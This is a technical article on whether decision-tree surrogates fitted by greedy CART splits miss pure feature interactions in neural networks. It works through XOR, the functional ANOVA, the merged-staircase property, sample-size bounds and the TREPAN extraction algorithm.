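# Do decision-tree surrogates of neural networks miss pure feature interactions?

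## Surrogate trees, greedy splits and pure interactions

A decision tree is a flow chart that makes predictions. Each node tests one input feature, such as whether a borrower's last payment came more than a month late, and each end point, or leaf, gives a prediction. Anyone can follow a small tree from top to bottom and see how it reaches an answer. A neural network computes its output from thousands or billions of numerical weights, and looking at them rarely explains an output. Analysts therefore sometimes fit a decision tree, called a surrogate tree, to the network's outputs and read it in place of the network.

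The usual fitting method is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. CART builds a tree one cut at a time, each time choosing the single feature that helps most at that step. It may therefore leave out combinations of features that matter only together and have no effect individually. This raises three separate questions, which all need a few definitions first: whether CART does leave these combinations out, whether neural networks depend on them, and whether a reader of the tree would be misled.

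### Fitting a tree to a model's outputs

The example code in *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, trains a small neural network on labelled data and runs it on the same inputs to collect its predicted labels. It then fits a tree of at most three levels to those predictions, without using the true labels. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* gives much the same steps for pricing car insurance, except that the analyst picks a new dataset and runs the original model on that.

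*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the general aim as finding, within a class of readable models, the $g$ that minimises $L(g,f)+\lambda R(g)$, where $L$ measures disagreement with the original model $f$ and $R$ penalises complexity. Most surrogates, from the early tree extractor TREPAN (1995) onwards, have to agree with the model only on a finite set of inputs, so they can omit parts of its behaviour. A few methods avoid this risk by requiring exact agreement everywhere, which is computationally hard.

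Fidelity is the closeness of the match between surrogate and model. For numerical outputs the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \left(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i)-\bar f\right)^2}$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output on input $i$, $g(x_i)$ is the tree's, and $\bar f$ is the network's average output. A value of 1 means a perfect match. A value of 0 means that the tree does no better than a constant guess at the average. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compute it both on the data to which they fit the surrogate and on fresh data. For class labels, the rate of agreement takes the place of $R^2$; a developer of one open-source explanation toolkit described exactly this division on GitHub in 2022.

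A surrogate can have high fidelity to its network without predicting real outcomes accurately. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs had a fidelity score of 0.9186 but underperformed at predicting the true costs.

Surrogate trees are best suited to settings where someone has to justify an automated decision. Herbinger and colleagues point to banking and insurance, where regulation makes opaque models hard to use. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, works through a credit-card example, and the software company H2O.ai, where Hall worked, teaches the method in its product tutorial. Other explanation methods are more common in finance, at least in Britain. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 81% of the firms using AI had some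 explainability method. The most popular were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%), both of which score features by how much they contribute to a prediction.

### How CART grows a tree

Suppose that a network scores six loan applicants for risk of default, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Applicant | Months late | Balance (thousands) | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 10 |
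| B | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| F | 2 | 9 | 70 |

CART starts with all six in one cell and predicts their average, 30, for everyone. The squared errors add up to 3,000. It then tries every possible cut on every feature. A cut sends the inputs with feature $j$ at or below some threshold $s$ to the left and the rest to the right, each side gets its own average as its prediction, and CART keeps the cut with the smallest remaining error:

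$$\min_{j,\,s}\;\sum_{\text{left}}(y-\bar y_{\text{left}})^2+\sum_{\text{right}}(y-\bar y_{\text{right}})^2$$

Months late has only one possible cut, between 0 and 2. It puts A, B and C on the left with no error, and D, E and F on the right with an average of 50 and an error of 600. There are five possible cuts on balance, and the best one, which isolates F, leaves an error of 1,080. So CART cuts on months late. The fall in error from 3,000 to 600 is the impurity decrease of that cut (most texts divide it by the number of inputs), and a tree that stopped here would have an $R^2$ of 1 − 600/3,000 = 0.8.

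CART then repeats the search within each cell. The left cell has no error left to remove. In the right cell, a cut on balance between 4 and 9 separates D and E from F and removes the remaining squared error of 600. The finished tree has three leaves, with predictions of 10, 40 and 70, and an $R^2$ of 1. On larger data, CART stops at some limit, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of inputs in a cell. For class labels, it replaces squared error with a measure of how mixed the classes are.

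CART is greedy: it optimises the next split given the cuts already made, never the partition as a whole (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*). It can therefore pass over a cut that gains nothing now but would make the following cut very good. Some tools replace CART's criterion. The package iml grows a conditional inference tree, two levels deep by default (R Documentation, *Decision tree surrogate model*). This tree chooses its splitting feature by a statistical test of association with the output, but it too considers features one at a time.

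### Reading interactions off the tree

In the loan example, balance makes no difference for applicants who pay on time but a difference of 30 points for those who pay late. This is an interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The tree shows it by testing months late first, then testing balance only for applicants who pay late.

Practitioners use this as a rule for reading surrogate trees. Hall writes that features "directly above or below one-another" in the surrogate tree may interact in the original model, and that features high in the tree, or frequent in it, are probably important. H2O.ai's tutorial *Task 8* similarly advises bank analysts that variables in vertical positions relative to each other "may exhibit strong interactions" in the underlying model.

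Hall applied the rule to a boosted tree ensemble (a sum of many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) that predicted credit-card default. A surrogate three levels deep had an average $R^2$ of 0.86. The path to its highest predicted risk split on the customer's latest repayment status, an earlier repayment status and an earlier bill, and Hall read this path as a potential interaction among the three. The tutorial calls a surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.84 on similar data "somewhat reliable". Hall warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that the tree represents the model, so analysts should always check an error measure before they trust the tree.

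Hall also tested the rule on simulated data with a known answer. The label was 1 when $x_1x_4+|x_8|x_9^2 \ge 0.42$ and 0 otherwise. Eight more features were pure noise, and Hall flipped about 15% of the labels. A boosted ensemble learned the task, and the four features that mattered appeared prominently in its surrogate tree, in positions that suggested interactions among them. The rule can only work on features that CART has split on.

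### Dividing a function into effects

To say which interactions CART might never cut on, one has to separate what a feature does alone from what it does in company. The functional ANOVA decomposition (the name comes from "analysis of variance") does this for any function of several features, a network's included. It writes the function as a sum:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

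Here $f_0$ is the average output, $f_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ alone, $f_{ij}$ is what features $i$ and $j$ contribute together beyond their separate contributions, and so on up to the group of all features. When features are independent, $f_i$ is the marginal effect of feature $i$, which is the average output with that feature held at a given value, minus $f_0$.

The same function can be split into single-feature and interaction terms in more than one way, because an analyst can shift amounts between these terms without changing any output. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows four sets of effects for two yes-or-no features that look contradictory but add up to the same function. The functional ANOVA requires every term to average to zero over each of its own features. This makes the decomposition unique (barring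 degenerate distributions) and leaves as little variance as possible in the terms that involve more features.

For features with two values the terms become very simple. Code each feature as +1 or −1, and let all combinations be equally likely. Then every function is a weighted sum of products of features,

$$f(x)=\sum_{S} c_S\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

with one weight $c_S$ for each group of features $S$, and each product is one ANOVA term. Mathematicians call this the Fourier expansion of $f$. To find $c_S$, multiply the output by the product of the features in $S$ and average over all inputs. The squared weights, apart from the constant's, add up to the variance of the output, and a first cut on feature $i$ lowers that variance by $c_i^2$.

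AND outputs 1 when both features are +1 and 0 otherwise, and its expansion is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_2+\tfrac14x_1x_2$. OR outputs 1 when at least one feature is +1 and 0 otherwise, and its expansion is $\tfrac34+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_2-\tfrac14x_1x_2$. Their interaction terms have the same size but opposite signs, and in both functions each feature also has an effect of its own. An interaction is called hierarchical when smaller groups of its features also have effects. Hierarchical interactions are the easy case for CART because the single-feature effects lead it to split on the features that interact.

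### Pure interactions

XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is +1. Its expansion is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12x_1x_2$, with no single-feature terms at all.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The average output is ½ over the rows with $x_1=+1$ and also over the rows with $x_1=-1$, and the same holds for $x_2$. Neither feature alone gives any information about the output, even though the two together determine it exactly.

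In CART's terms, the four rows of XOR start with a squared error of 1. A split on either feature leaves a 0 and a 1 on each side, so the error is ½ + ½ = 1 and the impurity decrease is zero. A second split, on the other feature, would reduce the error to zero, so a two-level tree can represent XOR perfectly. The difficulty is in finding that tree. If the data include a third feature with even a slight effect of its own, the greedy search splits on that feature instead. Blum and colleagues prove a general form of this zero-gain result.

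Their informal definition of a pure interaction is a joint effect of several features without any marginal effect that contains exactly one of them. The formal version, which covers a pair, requires that the two features are statistically independent of all the others, that the pair's ANOVA term is not zero, and that every ANOVA term containing one of the pair but not the other is zero. The last condition rules out single-feature effects as well as, say, an interaction between $x_1$ and a third feature that leaves out $x_2$. Their standard example with continuous features is $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$, for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The surface is high in two opposite corners and low in the other two, like a smoothed XOR.

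Larger groups of features can behave the same way. The product of $k$ features with values +1 and −1 depends only on whether the number of active features is odd or even. This function is called parity, and XOR is parity for $k=2$. Knowing nine of the features in a ten-feature parity does not help predict its value.

### Three notions that are easy to confuse

A feature without a marginal effect need not belong to a pure interaction. It may be irrelevant, or it may interact with a feature that does have a marginal effect, as in $x_2+x_1x_2$. Here $x_1$ has no marginal effect because its effect when $x_2=+1$ cancels its effect when $x_2=-1$. But $x_2$ has one, so CART splits on $x_2$ first. In the cell with $x_2=+1$, the function becomes $1+x_1$, so $x_1$ now has a marginal effect that CART can detect.

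The term "pure interaction" is also used in two ways. Lengerich and colleagues use "pure interaction effect" for the ANOVA term, which is the variance that a group of features explains and no smaller group can. Their algorithm takes the table of a pair's joint effects, subtracts the mean of each row and column, and moves the subtracted amounts into the single-feature terms, until every row and column averages to zero. For AND, this turns a table with one 1 and three 0s into a table of +¼ and −¼. The result is a purified term, and nearly every function with an interaction has one, whether or not its features also act alone. AND therefore has a pure interaction effect as Lengerich and colleagues define it, but not a pure interaction as Blum and colleagues do. From here on, "pure interaction" has only Blum and colleagues' meaning, and "purified term" covers Lengerich and colleagues'.

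| Function | Marginal effect of $x_1$? | Pure interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$? | Purified term for the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | no | no | no |
| $x_2+x_1x_2$ | no | no | yes |
| AND | yes | no | yes |
| XOR | no | yes | yes |

This difference affects how one reads experiments. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a 2016 study of random forests (averages of many randomised trees) on simulated genetic data, in which one data-generating model was called "interaction only". The model multiplied two gene variants together. Once purified, it contained a sizeable effect of each variant alone, so it did not test the hard case of a pure interaction. Hall's simulation has much the same problem. When $x_1$ is zero, the product $x_1x_4$ vanishes and the other two features determine the label; when $x_1$ is large, the sign of $x_4$ almost determines it. The average label will therefore generally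 shift with $x_1$, which gives CART something to split on.

### Purity depends on the inputs

Every average so far depends on the distribution of inputs, and a different distribution can turn a pure interaction into an ordinary one. If $x_2$ in the XOR example is +1 in 80% of cases, independently of $x_1$, the average output is 0.2 when $x_1=+1$ and 0.8 when $x_1=-1$. $x_1$ now has a large marginal effect, although the function has not changed.

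Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) point out in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that the product $x_1x_2$, which statisticians routinely use to represent an interaction between numerical features, is a purified effect only when the two features are uncorrelated and have mean zero. At a fixed value of $x_1$, the product averages to $x_1$ times the average of $x_2$ at that value. If $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and has a mean of 3, this is $3x_1$, a straight line. If both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, it is $\rho x_1^2$, a U-shaped curve. CART can find either pattern. Blum and colleagues accordingly describe their independence condition as an extreme scenario, though CART still struggled in their simulations when the features were correlated and so not completely hidden.

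The choice of distribution matters on real data too. In their work on purification, Lengerich and colleagues fitted readable models to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. When they computed the single-feature effects under different assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, the effects changed in size and occasionally in sign.

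An analyst building a surrogate tree chooses which inputs to run the network on, and that choice partly determines which of the network's interactions are pure. If the network computes XOR of two features, CART finds no useful first split in a sample that balances both features, but it finds a strong effect at the first split when one feature is active in 80% of the sample.

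## What has been proved about greedy splits

In the four-row XOR table, a first split on either feature gains nothing. A surrogate tree usually has many more features to choose from and keeps splitting after the first level, so it might still reach the right features later, by luck or indirectly. Since 2020, statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when this happens.

### Why the gain is zero

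For a feature with two values, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, write the impurity decrease in a cell $C$ as a product:

$$\Delta(k;C)=\operatorname{Var}(y\mid C)\cdot\operatorname{Corr}^2(y,x_k\mid C)$$

A cut on a two-valued feature $k$ replaces the cell's single average with one average for each value of the feature. A straight-line regression on the feature fits the same two averages, so the share of variance that the cut removes is the squared correlation between the feature and the target. In the loan example, months late takes two values, and its squared correlation with the score is 0.8, which matches the fall in error from 3,000 to 600.

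The formula holds in every cell, so it also covers the later cuts. Suppose that the cuts above a cell have fixed the features in a set $J$ at values $z_j$. In the Fourier expansion of the function, these features are now constants, and the weight on $x_k$ alone becomes

$$c_k(C)=\sum_{S\ni k,\;S\setminus\{k\}\subseteq J} c_S\prod_{j\in S\setminus\{k\}}z_j$$

When all combinations of feature values are equally likely, cutting cell $C$ on feature $k$ reduces the variance by $c_k(C)^2$. Cutting on a feature therefore reduces the variance only if earlier cuts have fixed all the other features in at least one of its terms. For the product $x_1x_2$, which is XOR up to a constant and a scale, cutting on either feature gives CART no gain until one of them has been fixed. Cutting on the other then removes all the variance.

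Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that the impurity decreases of all cuts, each weighted by the share of inputs that reach it, sum to the variance that the tree explains. Dividing this sum by the total variance gives $R^2$, which measures the tree's fidelity. A cut that doesn't decrease impurity adds nothing to $R^2$, even if it makes the next cut possible. In a tree that represents XOR perfectly, the feature at the root gets no credit and the feature below it gets all the credit. Scornet accordingly finds that impurity-based importance scores are ill-defined for a single tree when features multiply each other.

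For continuous features, the zero gain follows from a proposition by Blum and colleagues. Let features 1 and 2 form a pure interaction, and take any cell that no cut on either of them has shaped. Restrict $x_1$ to any part of its range. The average output in the restricted cell is the same as in the full cell. The proof takes the ANOVA terms in turn:

- Terms that contain both features average to zero, because $x_2$ still runs over its whole range and every ANOVA term averages to zero over each of its own features.
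- Terms that contain exactly one of the two do not exist, by the definition of a pure interaction.
- Terms that contain neither keep their average, because the pair is independent of all other features.

Both sides of a cut on $x_1$ therefore have the same average as the cell they came from, wherever the threshold lies. The impurity decrease is a weighted sum of the squared differences between each side's average and the cell's, so it is zero.

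### Which functions CART can follow

CART can still split on some features that have no marginal effect, as the example $x_2+x_1x_2$ showed. The table gives four functions of two-valued features and the $R^2$ that a greedy tree reaches at each level with unlimited data, ignoring splits that pick a relevant feature by chance.

| Function | Features without a marginal effect | $R^2$ after each level | Does CART find everything? |
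|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2$ | $x_2$ | 1/2, 1 | yes |
| $x_1x_2$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0, 0, … | no |
| $x_1+x_2x_3$ | $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1/2, 1/2, … | no |
| $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | $x_3$ | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | yes |

The first function is that example with the two features swapped. In the last, $x_3$ appears only in a three-way interaction, so it has no effect alone or with just one other feature. CART still splits on it, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each useful to cut on their own, and once a path has fixed both, $x_3$ determines the remaining variation. In $x_1+x_2x_3$, cutting on $x_1$ doesn't make either of the other features useful to cut. Each becomes useful only after a cut on the other, which Tan and colleagues call a "chicken and egg problem".

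The condition that separates the two kinds of function is the merged-staircase property, which Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced in 2022 to study the training of neural networks. List the sets of features $S_1,\dots,S_r$ whose weights in the Fourier expansion are not zero. The function has the property if one can order these sets so that each adds at most one feature that has not appeared before:

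$$\left|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\right|\le 1\quad\text{for every } i$$

For $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, the order $\{1\},\{2\},\{1,2,3\}$ works. For $x_1+x_2x_3$, no order works, because $\{2,3\}$ always adds two new features at once. The property is weaker than a full hierarchy of effects, because $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ satisfies it with a three-way interaction but no two-way interactions.

A pure interaction between two features always violates the merged-staircase property. Every term that contains one of the features also contains the other, so in any ordering the first such term adds two features at once. A function can also violate the property without containing a pure pairwise interaction. In $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3$, no pair meets Blum and colleagues' formal definition, because each feature in the pair also interacts with the third, but no feature has a marginal effect, so CART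 has no useful first split. The merged-staircase property is therefore the better guide to what a greedy tree will miss.

### How many samples a tree needs

With a finite sample, correlations are never exactly zero, so CART always finds some feature that looks slightly useful, and it may choose a relevant one by chance. Tan and colleagues therefore ask how many samples $n$ a tree needs before its expected squared error becomes small. They assume $d$ binary features with all combinations equally likely, and a function that depends on only $s$ of them.

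| Function | Greedy tree (CART) | Optimal tree |
|---|---|---|
| Has the merged-staircase property, with generic weights | grows like $\log d$ | grows like $\log d$ |
| Lacks the property | grows exponentially in $d$ | grows like $\log d$ |

An optimal tree here is the one with the smallest squared error on the sample among all trees of depth at most $s$. Its expected error is of the order $2^s\log d/n$, whatever the function. Tan and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a better order when the labels are noisy. The data therefore contain enough information, and a small tree that fits them exists, so the failure in the bottom left of the table comes from the greedy search.

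Finding the optimal tree takes far more computation than fitting a greedy one. CART needs about $nd$ operations to fit a tree of depth $s$, while an exhaustive search has to evaluate up to $d^{2^s}$ trees, or $10^{16}$ for 100 features and depth 3. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) still uses XOR with added noise features as its standard example of why a search should look more than one level ahead.

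The negative result extends beyond CART to any top-down method that scores each feature from that feature's values and the outputs in the cell, as long as swapping the feature's two values leaves the score unchanged. Replacing squared error with another one-feature statistic does not help, so the conditional inference trees in the iml package appear to have the same weakness. Random forests have it too, because each tree rarely splits on the relevant features and averaging the trees does not fix this.

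When only part of a function lacks the property, CART misses only that part. By Tan and colleagues' general theorem, the error is at least roughly the sum of the squared weights of the terms that greedy cuts cannot reach. For $3x_1+x_2x_3$, the total variance is 10 and the unreachable term accounts for 1, so a tree with a single cut on $x_1$ has an $R^2$ of 0.9 but does not capture the interaction at all.

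The positive result is restricted to generic weights because effects can cancel. Tan and colleagues give the example $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, which has the merged-staircase property. Where $x_1=-1$, the terms $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ cancel and the function becomes $-1+x_2x_3$, a pure interaction. CART gets stuck in that half of the data if it splits on $x_1$ first, but not if it splits on $x_2$ first. Almost any small change to the weights removes such exact cancellations, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution produce them with probability zero.

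### Why luck does not help

Tan and colleagues prove the negative result by comparing the tree with two others whose behaviour is easy to calculate, a technique called coupling. They cannot simply show that all correlations stay close to zero in every cell the tree could create, because CART chooses its cells after inspecting the data, and some of the enormous number of possible cells have large correlations by chance. Earlier arguments from XOR had remained informal for this reason.

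For the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$ among $d$ features, we follow one input from the root of the tree to its leaf. We then make two copies of the data, one without the column for $x_1$ and one without the column for $x_2$, and grow a tree on each.

In the copy without $x_1$, the output is a fair coin flip whatever the remaining features are, because $x_1$ was equally likely to be +1 or −1. The $d-1$ remaining columns are therefore interchangeable, and the path cuts on them in random order. A path with $L$ cuts includes $x_2$ with probability $L/(d-1)$. Since each cut halves the number of samples on average, the expected $L$ is at most $\log_2 n+2$. The same holds for $x_1$ in the other copy.

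The original tree cannot do much better than these two. A greedy criterion scores each feature from its own column and the outputs alone, so deleting the column for $x_1$ leaves every other score as it was. As long as the original path cuts on irrelevant features, both copies make the same cuts. Suppose that at some level the original path cuts on $x_1$. Then $x_1$ has the highest score there, and the copy without $x_2$ cuts on $x_1$ as well. The original path can therefore reach a relevant feature only if one of the two random paths does, and adding their probabilities gives

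$$P(\text{the path ever cuts on } x_1 \text{ or } x_2)\le\frac{2(\log_2 n+2)}{d-1}$$

For a million samples, $\log_2 n$ is about 19.9, so the numerator is 43.9. The table gives the bound for several sizes.

| Features $d$ | 10,000 samples | 1 million samples | 1 billion samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A path that cuts on neither feature ends in a leaf where the output is +1 for half the possible inputs and −1 for the other half. The leaf's prediction explains none of the variation in the output, so the bound also limits the tree's expected $R^2$ on fresh inputs. With 1,000 features and a million samples, this expected $R^2$ is at most 0.04. The bound depends on the number of samples $n$ only through its logarithm, so raising $n$ from ten thousand to a billion changes it little. The bound also implies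 that, to get an expected $R^2$ above one half, a greedy tree needs more than 7 million samples with 100 features and more than $10^{74}$ with 1,000.

For ten features the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, and a tree can in fact find the interaction by chance. With a million samples, every path can split on all ten features and still leave about a thousand samples in each of the 1,024 cells. A tree of that size represents XOR perfectly but is too large to read. The coupling argument depends only on path length, so it also covers trees that stop early. If the tree has at most three levels, the probability that a path reaches either feature is at most $6/(d-1)$. This bound is 0.67 for ten features and 0.06 for 100, and more samples do not raise it. For surrogate trees small enough to read, the depth limit therefore matters more than the amount of data.

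### Interactions that are nearly pure

Exact zeros are rare in practice, but Tan and colleagues also prove that the difficulty sets in gradually as a function approaches a pure interaction. For example, $\alpha x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has the merged-staircase property for every $\alpha$ except zero, but when $\alpha$ is small, $x_1$ has only a faint effect to guide CART's splits. A greedy tree then needs at least on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ samples, up to the exponential limit for the pure case. Ignoring constant factors, that is hundreds of samples for $\alpha=0.1$ and tens of thousands for $\alpha=0.01$. The optimal tree does not need more samples as $\alpha$ shrinks.

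It can also arise from ordinary rules. AND is a hierarchical interaction, but in an AND of $s$ features each single-feature effect has a weight of only $2^{-s}$. For ten features this is about 0.001, and the best first cut removes less than a thousandth of the variance. Up to logarithmic factors, CART needs between $2^{2s}/s$ and $s\,2^{2s}$ samples to learn the function, while an optimal tree needs about $2^s$. For ten features, CART needs roughly a hundred thousand to ten million samples, compared with about a thousand for an optimal tree. The gain from each cut grows with depth, because each correct cut leaves a shorter AND to learn.

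The proof of the near-pure result relies on noise in the labels. Tan and colleagues remove the weak terms from the function and show that noisy data from the two versions are hard to tell apart until $n$ is large, so a greedy tree behaves much the same on both. Their bound is proportional to the noise variance, so it is zero when the labels have no noise. The theorem about functions that lack the property altogether holds with or without label noise.

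### A condition for continuous features

Most features in banking or insurance are not two-valued. *Asymptotic Properties of High-Dimensional Random Forests* (Chi, Vossler and colleagues, 2020) provides the main guarantee for continuous features. It introduced the condition of sufficient impurity decrease, which requires that in every rectangular cell, however small, some cut removes at least a fixed share $\lambda$ of the variance within that cell. If the condition holds, CART can always find a cut that reduces the variance, and the paper proves that the error of a random forest falls as a power of the sample size.

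Mazumder and Wang (2023), in *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition*, sharpened the rate for a single tree. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error falls at least as fast as $n^{-\phi}$, where

$$\phi=\frac{-\log_2(1-\lambda)}{1-\log_2(1-\lambda)}$$

A linear function of one feature has $\lambda=3/4$, because cutting any interval in the middle removes three quarters of the variance within it. This gives $\phi=2/3$, so tripling the sample roughly halves the error. If the best cut is guaranteed to remove only a tenth of the variance, $\phi$ drops to 0.13, and halving the guaranteed error takes about 190 times as many samples.

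Chi and colleagues show that functions with interactions can satisfy the condition. With features uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, functions such as $X_1+X_2+X_1X_2$ satisfy it if the weights of terms that share an interacting feature do not differ in sign. The product $X_1X_2$ also satisfies it, but the standard pure interaction, $(X_1-0.5)(X_2-0.5)$, does not. It expands to $X_1X_2-0.5X_1-0.5X_2+0.25$, which has the same interaction as $X_1X_2$ but adds negative single-feature terms that exactly cancel the marginal effects CART would have used.

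Mazumder and Wang's examples are less relevant here because they contain no interactions. They are sums of single-feature functions, which satisfy the condition if each function has a clear trend on every interval or falls into a few pieces that do. Polynomials and strictly increasing functions with a bounded slope both qualify. Even for these sums, the guaranteed $\lambda$ is inversely proportional to the number of features.

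Chi and colleagues left open whether their condition is necessary. Tan and colleagues showed that, for two-valued features, the condition is equivalent to having the merged-staircase property in every cell and is slightly stricter than necessary. For example, the function $x_1+2x_2+2x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ fails the condition because it becomes a pure interaction where $x_1=-1$, but with enough data CART always splits on $x_2$ first and never creates that cell. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025), which studies trees that summarise estimates of how a treatment affects different people, compares its own assumption with both conditions. No equally complete answer exists for continuous features.

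### Where the cuts fall when there is no signal

A two-valued feature allows only one cut, but with a continuous feature CART also has to choose a threshold, and without a signal it tends to choose a bad one. Breiman and his co-authors called this an end-cut preference in their 1984 book. They proved that with a single feature and pure noise, the first cut in a large sample almost always puts a tiny fraction of the data on one side. In *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian (2022) worked out where the cut falls when the true function is constant, and found that predictions near the edges of the feature's range can be poor as a result.

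This happens because noise has more chances to produce a high score near the edges of the range than in the middle. In the middle, moving the threshold past a few samples hardly changes the two averages, so neighbouring cuts have nearly the same score. Near an edge, the smaller side contains only a handful of samples, and its average jumps with each one added or removed. The search therefore compares many cuts with almost unrelated scores, and one of them usually looks best.

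For a pure interaction this causes a second problem. Mazumder and Wang consider XOR on the unit square, where the function is 1 in two opposite quadrants and 0 in the others. A tree with cuts at 0.5 represents it exactly, but the first greedy cut fits only noise and probably lands near an edge of the square. Suppose CART happens to pick $x_1$ and cuts at 0.99. In the large cell on the left, low and high values of $x_1$ are still almost balanced, so the best cut on $x_2$ removes only about 0.01% of the variance. If the first cut had been at 0.5, the best cut on $x_2$ would have removed all of it. With continuous features, then, picking the right feature is often not enough, because the cut must also be in the right place.

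*Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) proves these results for any fixed number of features. *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) shows that the preference persists even when the function varies within a cell, as long as the variation is below the noise level. A weak marginal effect therefore does not reliably move the cut to a useful location.

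Lopsided cuts in a surrogate tree may be a warning sign that the feature being cut has a weak signal, but they are not conclusive. Klusowski (2019), in *Analyzing CART*, proved that cuts on features with a strong signal tend to fall further from the edges of the cell. However, *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* also constructs a function, flat at first and then rising in a straight line, for which very unbalanced cuts are compatible with the best possible accuracy.

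### What the assumptions leave out

The sharpest theorems assume independent binary features whose two values are equally likely. Tan and colleagues concede that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for any real dataset. The results depend more on some of these assumptions than on others.

Assuming two-valued features is mostly a convenience. Tan and colleagues extend the exponential bound to a version of XOR with continuous features, provided that cuts on irrelevant features stay reasonably balanced, since very uneven cuts could make the paths much longer. Assuming that continuous features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 loses little generality, because stretching or squeezing a feature's scale does not change which cuts CART can make. The general theory for continuous features is still incomplete. A variant of CART that may cut only at the midpoint of a cell misses even $\sin(\pi x_1)$,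 a function of one feature, because the curve has the same average on both sides of the middle.

Exact balance matters far more. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (Brutzkus and Daniely, 2019) studies ID3, a greedy tree algorithm for class labels, on functions that depend on only a few features. If the probabilities of any distribution with independent features are shifted slightly at random, ID3 learns these functions in a reasonable time, even parities. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) calls the hardness of learning such functions "extremely brittle" for this reason. It proves a similar result for certain kinds of dependent features, but with an algorithm other than the greedy tree.

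A small imbalance in the features helps CART mainly when the interaction involves only two or three of them. Suppose each feature is +1 in 55% of cases and −1 otherwise, so that its mean is 0.1. In the product of two features, the average output at a given $x_1$ is then $0.1x_1$, and a first cut on $x_1$ removes about 1% of the variance. A few thousand samples are plenty to detect this. In a product of five features, the average is $0.1^4x_1$, and the first cut removes about one part in a hundred million. The interaction is no longer pure, strictly speaking, but CART would need hundreds of millions of samples to detect the difference.

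Real data violate the independence assumption more often than the others, though CART also struggled with correlated features in Blum and colleagues' simulations. Positive results about trees also assume independence. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) proves that forests can recover certain interactions if the features are independent and uniformly distributed and no two interactions share a feature.

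Nearly all of this theory concerns collected samples, with a fixed distribution and often with noise. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) studies a problem closer to building a surrogate tree. It assumes that the investigator can query a yes-or-no function at will and that some small, shallow tree computes this function, then studies whether the greedy heuristic will also build a small tree that approximates it.

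## What changes when the labels come from a network

Instead of working from a fixed, noisy sample, someone building a surrogate tree can choose which inputs the network labels and label as many as they want. The labels have no noise because the network always gives the same output for the same input. Unlimited, noise-free labels help only with interactions that are not quite pure. Choosing the inputs can also help with pure interactions, but only if the fitting method uses that choice.

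### More labels for every cut

A tree that CART fits to a fixed sample runs short of data as it grows, because every cut divides the sample. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed TREPAN to get around this by querying the network at every node. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training examples and use its outputs as labels.
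2. Among the current leaves, pick the one where a further cut could add most fidelity. The score is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. Take the training examples that reach this leaf and add artificial inputs that pass every test on the path to it, until there are at least 1,000. The network labels the new ones.
4. Find the best cut on a single feature, using an information-based relative of impurity decrease.
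5. Starting from that cut, try to build an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions.
6. Create the new leaves, and query the network again to see whether each contains almost only one class. If so, leave it alone. Stop at 15 internal nodes, the size of a full tree with four levels.

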